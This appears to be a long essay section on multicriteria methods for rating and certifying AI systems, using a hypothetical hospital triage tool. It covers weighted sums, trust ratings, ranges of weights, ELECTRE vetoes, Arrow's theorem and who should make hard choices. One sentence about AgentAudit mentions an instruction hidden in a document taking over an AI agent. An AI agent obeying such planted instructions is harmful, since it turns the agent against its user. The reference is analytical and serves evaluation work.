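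An assessor should be suspicious of an AHP ranking if the scores add up to 1 however many versions are compared, because the ranking may then depend on which other versions were submitted. The assessor can check this by adding an exact copy of each version in turn. Where a supplier has turned words such as "better" into numbers, the assessor should also try other reasonable numbers.

### Splitting and double counting

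Splitting a requirement into parts can increase its total weight, an effect decision analysts call splitting bias. Suppose a panel divides safety into missed strokes and other missed emergencies. It should divide safety's weight of 0.4 between them, but because both sound serious, it might give each 0.3 and leave the other three requirements at 0.2 each. After rescaling, safety's share rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the versions score the same on both parts as they did on safety as a whole, A now beats B by 61.1 to 48.3. This reverses the ranking, even though the panel never decided that safety matters more.

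If the panel instead divided transparency into records that satisfy a hospital reviewer and records that satisfy an outside auditor, and gave each a weight of 0.2, B would win by 62.2 to 44.4. People who want a requirement to count for more therefore have a reason to ask for it to be divided into more detailed ones.

Removing a criterion can cause a similar problem. Mazurek and Calvo say that dropping a criterion on which all options score the same can reverse the ranking in additive models. This can't happen in a simple weighted sum, because dropping the criterion subtracts the same amount from every total, and rescaling the other weights multiplies all the totals by the same number. It can happen if the weights form a hierarchy. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.4, split equally between strokes and other emergencies. All versions miss the same number of strokes, so the panel drops that criterion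 and gives the full 0.4 to other emergencies. Differences between the versions on other emergencies now count twice as much.

If a requirement's total weight depends on how many lines it has in the table, the analysis has a splitting problem. An assessor can prevent this by weighting the four requirements first, then dividing each weight among that requirement's parts. To check a finished analysis, the assessor can add up the weights of each requirement's parts and ask the panel whether it accepts the total.

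Double counting occurs when one fact lowers the score on two criteria for the same reason. In the triage example, suppose the smaller group has 250 urgent patients in every 10,000 and the larger group has 750. One more missed patient from the smaller group raises the safety figure by 1 and widens the fairness gap by 0.4 points. With the weights and ranges used for A, B and C, the version's score falls by 3.3 points for safety and 2.7 for fairness, or 6.0 in total. One more missed patient from the larger group narrows the gap slightly, so the score falls by only 2.4 points.

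It may be right to count missed patients under two criteria, because missing a patient is a harm and concentrating the misses in one group is a further wrong. But it is a mistake if the panel gave safety a high weight because it was already thinking of the worse-served group. To check for this, the assessor can take a single event, trace every score it changes, and ask for the reason behind each change. If two reasons are the same, one criterion should be dropped or the two should share a weight.

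### When good results buy off a grave failure

Any weighted sum lets good results on some requirements compensate for a bad result on another, so a configuration can win despite a result that should have ruled it out. Under the exchange rates from the first example, a version with no fairness gap, no advantage for an attacker and perfect records would score 73.5 points more than A on those three requirements, enough to offset 22 more missed patients. It could miss 42 urgent patients in every 10,000 and still beat A, although it would then be more dangerous than the nurses' present practice and well beyond the limit of 35.

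To check whether a version could win despite a very bad figure on one requirement, the assessor can invent a version with the worst plausible figure on that requirement and perfect figures on the rest, then see whether it would win. Looking at the actual versions won't show this, because none of them is so lopsided.

Kujawski warns against using a compensating formula for "musts", and describes an alternative that multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

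*V*(*a*) = *v*₁(*a*)^*w*₁ × *v*₂(*a*)^*w*₂ × *v*₃(*a*)^*w*₃ × *v*₄(*a*)^*w*₄

A zero on any criterion now makes the whole total zero. This is harsher on grave failures, but the effect depends on what a zero means. On the scales used for A, B and C, it means the worst figure submitted. A scores zero on privacy and transparency, so its total is zero, even though both of its figures are acceptable.

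It is safer to apply the minimum levels first and score only the configurations that pass, so that a strong result on one requirement can offset a weak one on another only above those levels. The assessor must keep the scales fixed, because removing C and D would otherwise change the ranges. The next section covers an alternative, methods that let a serious objection block a configuration with a good total.

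### Trust scores for AI systems

Several organisations now publish overall trustworthiness scores for AI systems or the companies behind them, and the checks above apply to these scores too. The Boston Global Forum (2026), an American non-profit, launched one such score, the AIWS Trust Rating, in February 2026 for governments, health systems and companies. Under the formula in its *AIWS Trust Standards* (2026), assessors give a system 0 to 10 on each of eight standards, and a weighted sum produces a total out of 100.

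| Standard | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 16% |
| Accountability and human oversight | 15% |
| Fairness, truthfulness and information integrity | 14% |
| Transparency and explainability | 13% |
| Security and resilience | 12% |
| Privacy and data dignity | 12% |
| Monitoring and continuous assurance | 10% |
| Incident reporting and learning | 8% |

The rating's scale has fixed descriptions for each level, so one system's score doesn't depend on which others applied. The Forum also publishes its weights with a reason for each. But the reason for privacy's weight is just "Fundamental rights protection", which doesn't explain why privacy gets 12% rather than 8% or 16%. The weights imply that going from no safety to exemplary safety is worth exactly twice as much as the same improvement in incident reporting, and it is doubtful that anyone asked to compare the two would say so.

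The rating fails the test for compensation. A system with 0 on privacy and 10 on everything else scores 88. That puts it in the top tier, "Fully Trusted", which starts at 80 and makes a system eligible for use in all domains. With 0 on incident reporting as well, it scores exactly 80 and stays in the top tier. A system that gets 7 on all eight standards, meaning independent auditors have confirmed it as adequate on each, scores 70 and is only "Conditional".

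The Forum has anticipated part of this problem. In high-risk settings, including emergency healthcare, a system must reach at least 7 out of 10 on every part of the standards for safety, accountability and fairness. Privacy, security and transparency have no such minimum. A hospital triage tool with no evidence of privacy protection could still be "Fully Trusted" under the formula. A panel reviews each score before it becomes final and might refuse to approve such a tool, but the published rules for the tiers don't require it to.

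*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of ten scores to rate AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Because an average can hide one severe failure behind nine good results, it caps the total at 30 out of 100 for any agent that scores 29.9 or less on security, on faithfulness to what its tools report, or on the integrity of its execution. The cap prevents high scores elsewhere from offsetting the worst results on those three measures, but it also means that a tiny difference in one score can sharply change the total. An agent with 30 on security and 100 on everything else gets 94.4, while one with 29.9 on security gets 30. The cap doesn't cover alignment, which here means whether the model reasons soundly about harmful requests, so an agent with 0 on alignment and 100 on the rest would score 90.

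AgentAudit also shows how hard it is to avoid double counting. If an instruction hidden in a document takes over an agent, it can lower both the score for keeping to the user's instructions (weight 0.15) and the security score (weight 0.08). Nag and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are defaults that still need empirical calibration, and they report all ten scores beside the total.

Other ratings are harder to test. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes a service that grades AI models from A to F on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The service usefully grades each of the six separately, but the announcement doesn't say how those grades combine into the overall one. Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?* reports on a ranking of 500 companies by the news site Cybernews. Cybernews scores each company from 0 to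 100 on four weighted categories (security, data privacy, transparency and public perception) and calls those with 75 or more "AI Trustworthiness Leaders". If the four weights were equal, a company could score zero for data privacy and still reach 75 with full marks in the other three categories.

German standards work has moved away from averaging. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) describes a method for an AI trust label with levels from A to G. Certain failures automatically give a criterion a G, but the level for a whole value, such as privacy, is the rounded average of its criteria's levels, so two As and a G make a C. A standard for low-risk AI published in November 2025 draws partly on the paper's catalogue but gives a pass or a fail, with no overall weighted total. According to the OECD's *MISSION KI* page,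 each criterion must reach a minimum level that depends on how much protection the application needs, and the minimum is an A when the need is high.

A working group of the engineering association IEEE also keeps the results separate. In April 2026 it approved a first draft of a standard that gives an AI system seven scores, one for each principle, and it intends the standard as a basis for rating and certification. With separate scores, a hospital can see if a tool is weak on privacy. But if it has to choose between two tools that each do better on some of the seven principles, it still needs a way to weigh the scores against each other.

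## Comparing configurations without a single score

With a weight of 0.4 on safety and 0.2 on each other requirement, B beat A by 1.3 points out of 100, and a slightly lower rating for transparency would have put A ahead. A panel that can't defend such exact weights can instead check which comparisons hold across a range of weights. It can also treat weights as votes and let a large shortfall on one requirement block the result, or drop weights and count the requirements on which each configuration does better. These methods require less of the panel than an exact score does, but they can leave some configurations unranked or produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

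### A range of weights

Suppose the supplier submits A, B and C, scored on the same 0-to-100 scales as before. The panel disagrees about safety's weight, *s*, but agrees to divide the rest equally among the other three requirements. A's scores on those three average 22.2, B's average 80 and C's average 33.3, so the totals are:

- A: 100*s* + 22.2(1 − *s*)
- B: 16.7*s* + 80(1 − *s*)
- C: 33.3(1 − *s*)

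A beats B only if 83.3*s* > 57.8(1 − *s*), so safety's weight, *s*, must exceed about 0.41. The table includes the hospital's current practice, N, scored by extending the same scales beyond 0 and 100.

| Safety's weight | A | B | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45.6 | **61.0** | 23.3 | 35.8 |
| 0.4 | 53.3 | **54.7** | 20.0 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | **61.1** | 48.3 | 16.7 | 6.5 |

If the panel will defend any weight from 0.3 to 0.5, it can't rank A against B. But both beat C and N at every weight in that range, so the panel can reject C and N without agreeing on an exact weight.

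This reasoning follows supervaluation, a theory of vague language. Under this theory, a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Each weight from 0.3 to 0.5 is one way of making "more acceptable for emergency triage" precise. "A is better than C" is therefore true, and "A is better than B" is neither true nor false. "No configuration beats both A and B" is true because it holds at every weight.

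The panel now has to defend the two ends of the range instead of a single number. This is usually easier, since moving the upper end from 0.5 to 0.45 doesn't change the result. But if the upper end were 0.40, B would win across the whole range, so a panel that chooses 0.40 needs a good reason. The panel also has to consider the scales when it sets the range, because the same weights imply different exchange rates on different scales.

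Dividing the remaining weight equally is also a judgment. With safety fixed at 0.4, a weight of 0.3 on transparency and 0.15 each on fairness and privacy puts B ahead by 57.7 to 50.0. A weight of 0.1 on transparency and 0.25 each on fairness and privacy puts A ahead by 56.7 to 51.7. A panel that is also unsure about these weights should vary all four. If it allowed every possible set of weights, it could eliminate only dominated configurations, which it could have done without using weights.

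### Configurations that nothing beats

A and B are both maximal, because no available configuration is better than either. Neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as every alternative. The economist Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that a reasoned choice needs only a maximal option. In Sen's example, a man named Ashraf can prevent either the destruction of the historic city of Nineveh, in which nobody would die, or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere. He may be unable to rank these two outcomes and still be sure that either is less terrible than the destruction of all of Iraq. If those three are his options, he has good reason to accept one of the first two and no good reason to accept the third.

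For Sen, when A and B are unranked, "A is at least as good as B" and "B is at least as good as A" can both be false. Under supervaluation, both statements would be neither true nor false. Sen also calls a ranking tentatively incomplete if more information or thought could fill the gap, and assertively incomplete if the gap is the conclusion of the reasoning. A and B are maximal in either case, but only a tentative gap gives the panel a reason to keep investigating.

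A common complaint about maximality is that it leaves too many options. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), he imagines two leaders, George and Tony, who disagree about the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first and immediate withdrawal last, while Tony ranks them the other way round. Both put phased withdrawal in the middle, but closer to the worst option than to the best. Phased withdrawal is maximal because there is no alternative that both men prefer to it. But it doesn't come first for George, for Tony, or under any weighted average of their views, so Levi prohibits it.

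Levi states this test for expected utilities. Jitendranath's *Optimization and Beyond* describes the version for values, where an option is permissible only if it is best according to at least one permissible way of evaluating the options.

The triage supplier could produce a similar case. Suppose it adds a version E that misses 26 patients, has a fairness gap of 4.5 points, gives an attacker an advantage of 3.5 points and lets a reviewer reconstruct 77.5% of decisions. Each figure is halfway along its scale, so E scores 50 whatever the weights. E beats A when safety's weight is 0.3 and beats B when it is 0.5. Neither A nor B beats E across the whole range, so E is maximal. But at least one of them beats E at every weight, because both score 54.1 even where they tie, so E fails Levi's test.

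Supervaluation supports Levi here. "A is better than E" and "B is better than E" are each neither true nor false, but "something is better than E" is true at every weight. E is also not a sensible hedge for a panel that believes one weight is correct but doesn't know which, because a configuration's average score over the possible weights equals its score at the average weight, and A or B beats E there too.

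E would win if the panel compared only each configuration's lowest score within the range. E's lowest is 50, B's is 48.3 and A's is 45.6. But this rule depends entirely on the ends of the range. Raising the upper end from 0.5 to 0.55 would lower B's worst score to 45.2, putting B below A without any new information about either.

Levi's test permits E in a choice between A and E, and in a choice between B and E, but not when all three are available. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, counts this pattern against the test, on the principle that an option worth choosing from each of two menus should still be worth choosing when the menus are combined. The objection seems weak in this case because the panel can explain why E drops out. When A is the only rival, E wins at the lower weights for safety, but once B is added, E no longer wins at any weight.

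Bradley accepts that maximality may be too permissive. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays £1.01 if the next ten all land heads and 1p otherwise. The second is better only if the coin almost always or almost never lands heads, but maximality permits it because those biases are possible. But Bradley finds that each of the stricter rules he examines violates some other attractive principle. He concludes that a rational choice must at least be undominated across the permissible evaluations, but he doesn't claim that this is enough to make it a good choice.

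If too many configurations survive, the panel should first look for reasons to narrow the range of weights. It might learn, for example, that a nurse will not check the tool's decisions, and then it could no longer defend the lowest weights for safety. Switching to a stricter rule without such a reason shortens the list but doesn't justify the choice any better. Sen adds that people often need only a partial ranking. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could agree that slavery should end without agreeing on what an ideal society would look like. A panel can likewise reject C and N without agreeing on the best triage tool.

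Jitendranath objects that choosing an option isn't justified just because no alternative is better. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, Sophie must decide which of her two children a Nazi guard will spare. If neither choice is better, both are maximal, so Sen's rule implies that either is rationally justified and that she doesn't face a hard choice. Sen's favourite example is a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better. Jitendranath replies that the danger of starving gives the donkey a reason to treat the haystacks as equally good.

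That answer doesn't apply to A and B. Keeping N means missing 10 more urgent patients per 10,000 than B would, which is a strong reason not to refuse both versions. It doesn't make A and B equally good, since a slightly improved A would still rank below B when safety's weight was 0.3. Jitendranath's objection is more persuasive as a warning about what maximality establishes, which is a reason for the panel to exclude C and N but not a reason to pick A over B.

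### Outranking and vetoes

Outranking methods compare two configurations at a time. The French mathematician Bernard Roy developed the best-known family of them, called ELECTRE, a French acronym for "elimination and choice expressing reality". One configuration outranks another if there are enough reasons to think it at least as good and no strong reason to deny it. In a simple version, the assessor checks this in two steps:

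1. Add up the weights of the requirements on which the first configuration is at least as good as the second. The sum must reach a required majority, such as 0.6.
2. Look at the requirements on which the first configuration is worse. If it falls short on any of them by more than a set amount, called a veto threshold, it doesn't outrank the second, however large the sum.

Suppose safety again has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, and the panel sets one veto, at a difference of 8 missed patients per 10,000. B is at least as good as A on fairness, privacy and transparency, which gives exactly the required 0.6, but it misses 10 more patients per 10,000, so the veto applies. A is at least as good as B only on safety, which gives 0.4, below the threshold. Neither outranks the other, so in ELECTRE they are incomparable. Two configurations that outrank each other are indifferent. A total score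 can't represent the difference between incomparable and indifferent pairs.

*An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* lists as a strength that these methods weigh reasons for and against a preference without requiring commensurable performances. The weights are voting powers, so nobody has to decide how many missed patients a point of privacy is worth. The supplier also can't change the result for A and B by submitting D, because D's figures aren't used in that comparison. This holds only if the panel fixes the veto in the requirement's own units. Some versions of the method divide a shortfall by the largest difference between the two configurations on any requirement, which again requires a common scale.

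The drawback is that the method ignores the size of most differences. Consider a version of A that misses 28 patients instead of 20 but has slightly better figures on the other three requirements: a fairness gap of 3.9 points, an attacker's advantage of 5.9 points and 61% reconstructable decisions. It outranks A because it has a majority of 0.6 and its shortfall of 8 patients doesn't exceed the veto threshold. Few people would accept eight more missed patients for such tiny gains. If it missed one more patient, the veto would apply even if it had no fairness gap, revealed nothing to an attacker and kept perfect records.

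The cut-offs can also decide the result:

| Rules | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority of 0.6, veto above 8 missed patients | Neither outranks the other |
| Majority of 0.6, veto above 10 missed patients | B outranks A |
| Majority of 0.65, no veto | Neither outranks the other |
| Majority of 0.6, veto above 8, fairness differences of up to 1 point count as ties | A outranks B |

The last row depends on measurement error. According to *Electre Methods*, thresholds allow for imperfect knowledge of the data. If A's fairness gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, a panel could reasonably treat A's 4 points and B's 3 as a tie. A is then at least as good as B on both safety and fairness, so its support rises to 0.6. Since no veto applies to A, it outranks B. If the panel also set a veto at 30 percentage points of transparency, that veto would block A too, because the share of A's decisions that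 can be reconstructed is 35 points lower than B's.

Some of these cut-offs are easier to defend than others. The laboratory can estimate the margin of error. Doctors can discuss whether 8 extra missed patients per 10,000, or 40 a year in a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients, is enough to block a configuration. It is much harder to explain why the majority should be 0.6 rather than 0.65. More elaborate versions of ELECTRE replace the sharp cut-offs with degrees of support and objection, so that small changes matter less, but they require further thresholds.

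Munda (2003), in *Multicriteria Assessment*, argues that methods for public decisions should rely on as few outside parameters as possible. Outranking does poorly by that standard. With four requirements, it needs a weight, a margin for ties and a veto for each, plus the required majority, which makes 13 parameters. A panel should therefore recalculate the result with other reasonable cut-offs and report which conclusions still hold. In the example, B outranks N under all four sets of rules, while A fails to outrank N under the third, where its support is 0.6 and the required majority is 0.65. The conclusion that B outranks N is therefore much safer than any conclusion about how A compares with B.

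Munda also asks whether minorities should have a veto, since giving weight to a criterion in effect gives weight to a group of people. This suggests that protecting particular groups is a better reason for a veto than preventing extreme results. A veto on privacy would protect the people whose records trained the model, and a veto on the fairness gap would protect the worse-served patients. The panel could then ask how large a loss those people could reasonably refuse, instead of choosing a threshold that happens to produce an acceptable ranking.

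### Counting requirements and going round in circles

The simplest method uses no weights and no vetoes. One configuration beats another if it is better on more requirements. B beats A by three to one, however many more patients it misses. With three or more configurations, counting may not even produce a winner. Suppose three versions of another tool, P, Q and R, have these rankings:

| | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
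|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| **Q** | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| **R** | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Q beats P on fairness and privacy, P beats R on safety and fairness, and R beats Q on safety and privacy. Whichever version the assessor picks, another beats it on two of the three requirements, so no version is maximal. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern for voters in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls it the paradox of voting.

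An assessor who compares the versions one pair at a time might not notice the cycle, and whoever sets the order of the comparisons can choose the result. If the assessor compares P with R first and then the winner with Q, Q wins. Starting with P and Q makes R the winner, and starting with Q and R makes P the winner.

Outranking can produce the same cycle. If the three requirements have equal weights, the winner of each pairwise comparison has two-thirds of the weight, which is more than the required 0.6. Requiring more than two-thirds would prevent cycles of three, but four configurations can form a cycle unless the required majority exceeds three-quarters. With four equally weighted requirements, only unanimity exceeds three-quarters, so the method would do little more than check for dominance.

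Jitendranath proposes treating the members of such a cycle as if they were equally good and allowing the assessor to choose any of them. His defence relies partly on the principle that if X is an acceptable choice from a group, and Y is acceptable in a choice between X and Y, then Y is still acceptable when it is added to the group. This reasonable-sounding principle can lead the assessor to choose a dominated configuration.

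Suppose the supplier adds S, which ranks immediately below P on all three requirements, so P dominates it. S still beats R on safety and fairness, just as P does. If P, Q and R count as tied, R is acceptable, and since S beats R, Jitendranath's principle makes S acceptable too. The assessor could then certify S even though P is better on every requirement. Removing dominated configurations first would prevent this, but it means giving up the principle in such cases. Even then, treating P, Q and R as tied only allows the assessor to choose among them and doesn't show that they are equally good.

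### Arrow's theorem

A better way of combining the rankings might be expected to avoid the cycle. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of a very general kind has some such defect. Arrow's theorem concerns voters, but it also applies to requirements. Suppose there are at least three configurations, and all the assessor knows is how each requirement ranks them. An ideal method would meet five conditions:

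- It works for every possible set of rankings. An assessor can't turn a supplier away because its products happen to form an awkward pattern.
- It ranks all the configurations from best to worst, allowing ties, with no gaps and no cycles.
- If one configuration is better than another on every requirement, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two configurations depends only on how the requirements rank those two. Submitting D can't change the order of A and B.
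- No single requirement settles every comparison in which it favours one configuration over another.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions. Counting requirements fails the second because it can produce a cycle. Strict priority for safety fails the fifth. Dominance doesn't give a complete ranking, since it leaves A, B, C and N unranked, but it meets all the other conditions.

The theorem assumes that the assessor has only rankings, so it doesn't show that every choice between requirements is arbitrary. An assessor usually knows more. The test results, for instance, show that A misses 10 fewer patients than B, not just that A is safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Sen and others took the theorem to show that satisfactory social choices need richer information than rankings provide.

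Measured figures alone don't solve the problem. The panel can express missed patients per 10,000 or per 100,000, and this choice shouldn't affect the verdict. If nothing connects the units of safety with those of privacy, the panel can't tell whether A's lead on safety is larger than B's lead on privacy. It knows only which configuration is better on each requirement, unless it also judges what size of difference matters, as it does when it sets a veto.

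The impossibility no longer holds if the panel has cardinal comparability, meaning that it can compare the size of a difference on one requirement with the size of a difference on another. A weighted sum on fixed scales can then rank every configuration while meeting the other conditions, once those are restated for scores. But a panel with that much information already has the common scale it was trying to avoid. Using a range of weights assumes only that the panel can compare differences roughly, so it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

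### Can a method work with incommensurable values?

Some advocates of MCDA see this incompleteness as a strength. Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998), in *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*, distinguish strong from weak comparability. Under strong comparability, a single comparative term, such as "more valuable", can rank all the options. Under weak comparability, some conflicts of value can't be reduced to one measure, but people can still choose rationally using practical judgment. They argue that MCDA can put weak comparability into practice.

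The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath gave the example of two factories that make the same quantity of the same product. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, and the other uses 300 workers and 40 tons. In a market, prices would show which is cheaper. Neurath was considering a planned economy, where the choice might depend on whether solar or water power would replace coal, and on how much the planners cared about future generations who might freeze without coal. He saw no way to reduce such plans to a single unit, but planners could still discuss these questions and choose.

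Critics of MCDA reply that its scores require trade-offs, just as cost-benefit analysis does. Martinez-Alier and colleagues agree that this is true of methods that add up utilities, including the additive model. Their claim concerns methods that limit compensation, for example with vetoes. They don't expect any algorithm to solve a conflict of values by itself, and see the method as a way to organise the discussion.

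This more limited claim is right about outranking. The panel reached its result for A and B without an exchange rate between missed patients and privacy. But outranking still requires coarser judgments about how much the requirements matter relative to one another. The panel's weights imply that fairness, privacy and transparency together can outweigh safety, and its veto implies that no gain on those three could make up for a ninth extra missed patient.

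Martinez-Alier and colleagues also borrow an argument from the philosopher Peter Geach, which resembles Chang's point about covering considerations. A good economist may not be a good person, so when someone says "X is better than Y," we can ask "a better what?" They infer that one comparison may not cover everything people value about, say, a piece of land, which can be a good habitat and a poor farm. The argument is weaker for A and B, because the panel only wants to know which is the better triage tool.

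Munda (2013), in *On the Foundations of Well-Being Economics and Policy*, goes further, arguing that accepting incommensurability is the only rational way to compare options under several policy objectives. This is too strong. If a panel had well-justified exchange rates, it would be irrational to ignore them and let a version that misses eight more patients outrank A because of three tiny advantages. The case for these methods is strongest when the panel has looked for such rates and can't justify any.

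### What an "incomparable" result means

Using a range of weights or using ELECTRE can leave A and B unranked, though for different reasons. Neither method shows that A and B are incomparable in the philosophers' sense, which means that no positive relation of value holds between them.

When a range of weights leaves two versions unranked, the reason could be vagueness or parity. If the weights are different ways of making "acceptable" precise, it is indeterminate which version is better. If they represent preferences that reasonable people may hold, then reasonable people may prefer either version, which is how Rabinowicz defines parity. The weights could also be guesses about one correct weight that nobody knows. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, so the panel has to say what its range represents before anyone can interpret the result.

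The range of weights also passes the small-improvement test. If A missed 19 patients instead of 20, it would beat the original A at every weight. But it would beat B only if safety's weight exceeded 0.39. Because 0.39 is still inside the range, the improved A and B would remain unranked. We would expect this under both parity and vagueness.

The simple version of ELECTRE fails the test. The original A is as good as the improved A on fairness, privacy and transparency, which gives it a majority of 0.6, and a difference of one missed patient is too small for a veto. Each therefore outranks the other, and the method treats them as indifferent, even though the improved A dominates the original and is better on any account of parity or vagueness.

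An ELECTRE verdict of "incomparable" means that, under the chosen weights and cut-offs, the panel doesn't have enough support to declare either configuration at least as good as the other. The verdict is therefore not equivalent to parity or vagueness. If raising the veto threshold from 8 missed patients to 10 changes "incomparable" to "B outranks A", the panel has learned how much the verdict depends on its rules, but nothing new about the value of the two tools.

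## Choosing among the configurations that remain, and who should choose

A and B both remain because each meets the minimum levels and the panel can defend weights that favour either one. The hospital needs only one triage tool, so somebody has to choose between them.

If the panel simply didn't know which version was better, more evidence would help. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, considers the different problem of how to guide a person when it is indeterminate what they morally ought to do. The assessor could certify both versions, since each is good enough, but the hospital would then have to choose between them.

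### Picking one or drawing lots

The quickest solution is to pick either version. Sen's maximality test allows this because no available version is better than A or B. Choosing quickly also matters because, at a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year, six months of debate would lead to about 25 more missed patients than adopting B at once.

But if the panel gives no reason for its choice, nobody can rule out a hidden one. Suppose the supplier pays the assessor and would rather sell A because it is cheaper to run. An assessor who picks A without giving a reason can't show that the supplier's preference had no influence. Drawing lots removes that suspicion. It also gives the people who would do better under A the same chance as those who would do better under B, which is fair if their claims are equally strong. However, the lack of a ranking between A and B doesn't show that the claims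 are equal.

de Fine Licht (2025), in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, rejects random choice for two reasons. People affected by a high-stakes decision need a justification that they could accept, and a coin toss doesn't address what they disagree about. Random choices can also add up badly, a point de Fine Licht takes from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou. Suppose a hospital uses A+, the version of A that misses 19 patients instead of 20. At the first renewal a coin toss replaces it with B, and at the next a coin toss replaces B with A. Each change was between unranked versions, but the hospital now has a tool that is worse than the one it started with.

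A rule against switching without a reason would prevent that sequence. The demand for justification is harder to meet. A lottery can be justified as impartial, but patients are unlikely to find that convincing unless somebody has first looked for better reasons and found none.

### Adding a secondary criterion

A panel can also add a criterion that it uses only when the main ones don't produce a winner. Herlitz (2019) calls such procedures two-step models and shows that they risk violating Basic Contraction Consistency, the principle that someone who chooses an option from a menu should still choose it when some of the other options are removed.

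Suppose the panel removes any version that another version beats at every safety weight from 0.3 to 0.5, then picks the cheapest of those left. A costs the least, followed by B and then A+.

| Versions submitted | Left after the first step | Cheapest of those left |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+ and B | A+ and B | **B** |
| A and B | A and B | **A** |

The panel chooses B when all three versions are available, but switches to A if the supplier withdraws A+, which the panel had rejected. A supplier that wanted to sell B could therefore submit A+ just to eliminate A, much as submitting D changed the winner under a weighted sum.

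Herlitz suggests restricting the secondary criterion much as supervaluation restricts how a vague word can be made precise. Any precise meaning of "bald", for instance, must still count every clearly bald man as bald. Similarly, the panel could require that the secondary criterion never reverse a ranking from the first step. Price fails this test because it ranks A above A+. The number of missed patients passes, and with that criterion the panel would choose A+ from the three versions and A from the two.

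A criterion can satisfy the condition, and so produce consistent choices, without being neutral. "Fewest missed patients" selects A and "clearest records" selects B, though both satisfy the condition. A panel that chooses the criterion after seeing the figures can therefore choose the winner. It might also count the same advantage twice. For example, a rule to prefer the version whose faults are easier to find would favour B for its clear records, which the panel has already considered under transparency.

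A secondary criterion also doesn't show that the version it selects is better. In the small-improvement argument, missing one fewer patient didn't make A better than B, and being slightly easier to install wouldn't either. If a secondary criterion were important enough to change the overall ranking, it would belong among the main ones. It does give the panel a rule for choosing, which people on both sides might reasonably accept if they agree on it before anyone knows which version it selects.

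### Committing to a choice

Chang's answer to hard choices relies on the will. If a career in law and a career in philosophy are on a par, the reasons for each don't settle the choice, but on Chang's view a person can commit to philosophy and so create a new reason to pursue it. Someone who merely picks philosophy can drop it the next day without going against any reason, while someone who has committed to it has a reason to continue. Commitment would also prevent the bad sequence of coin tosses, since a hospital committed to missing as few emergencies as possible wouldn't replace A+ with B.

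Chang framed this answer for people choosing how to live their own lives, but a certifier acts for others. A person who commits to philosophy bears most of the consequences if it goes badly. When an assessor commits to clear records, a patient with chest pain bears the higher risk, and it is hard to see how the assessor's will could give that patient a reason to accept it. Certifiers are also supposed to be interchangeable. If one body committed to safety and another to transparency, suppliers could take each product to the body that suited it.

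People do sometimes make commitments on behalf of others. Parents choose a religious or a secular upbringing for their children, and a city council may commit to public transport at the expense of drivers. The parents have authority because they are responsible for the child, and the council has it because people elected it. A public health authority could likewise commit to triage decisions that patients can question, and accept that B misses more patients. It would have to tell patients this and get a mandate from them or their representatives. A certifier has authority only to decide whether a product meets the requirements. It can check that a body with a mandate has made the commitment, but it shouldn't make the commitment itself.

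Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Chang's ideas to AI development. Chang considered a single person or authority, but they consider many stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, which they say makes hard choices "inherently political". In their framework, a commitment is a pledge that developers make to stakeholders about how a system is intended to operate. They argue that developers should identify where hard choices arise, from defining the task to putting the system into use, and give stakeholders ways to respond rather than make those choices on their behalf.

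Dobbe and colleagues argue that the usual kinds of feedback are each tied to one view of why people disagree:

- Learning people's preferences from their behaviour assumes that there is a right answer that the developers don't yet know.
- Refusing a system outright fits the view that no single scheme can capture all human values.
- Testing for equitable outcomes fits the view that different communities use words such as "fair" differently.

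They want developers to combine these and to make room for dissent that challenges the system's specification itself. For instance, a nurse who objects that the tool shouldn't sort patients by urgency alone is challenging what it was designed to do, not just reporting an error.

A pledge solves part of the problem with Chang's answer, because it gives other people a claim that a private resolution does not. If the supplier pledges that reviewers will be able to reconstruct 95% of decisions, patients can complain when the figure falls to 80%. But the supplier still needs a way to decide which pledge to make. The problem also changes when there are many choosers instead of one. If future emergency patients clearly prefer A, and the people whose records trained the model clearly prefer B, the two groups need a fair way to settle their conflict of interests, even if neither faces a hard choice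 in Chang's sense.

### Deliberating and then voting

In *Social Choice, Nondeterminacy, and Public Reasoning*, Herlitz and Sadek (2021) argue that independent criteria can eliminate some options but can't ground a reasonable choice among the rest, so society has to deliberate in public. As de Fine Licht describes their proposal, stakeholders first exchange reasons, which can produce new grounds for preferring one option, and then choose by a method such as voting.

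The triage example shows how discussion can produce a new reason. Suppose, as before, that 750 of every 1,000 urgent patients belong to the larger group and 250 to the smaller, worse-served one. Someone from the smaller group might ask how many of that group's urgent patients each version misses.

| | Missed in the larger group | Missed in the smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
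| **B** | 2.25% | 5.25% | 3 points |

B has the narrower gap only because it serves the larger group much worse, and it serves the smaller group slightly worse too. People who value equality for its own sake may still count the narrower gap in B's favour, but the group that the fairness measure was meant to protect gains nothing from it. This makes one of the three reasons for B much weaker, but it doesn't settle the choice, because B still has better privacy and clearer records. The panel could have worked this out from the data on its own, but it had no particular reason to look.

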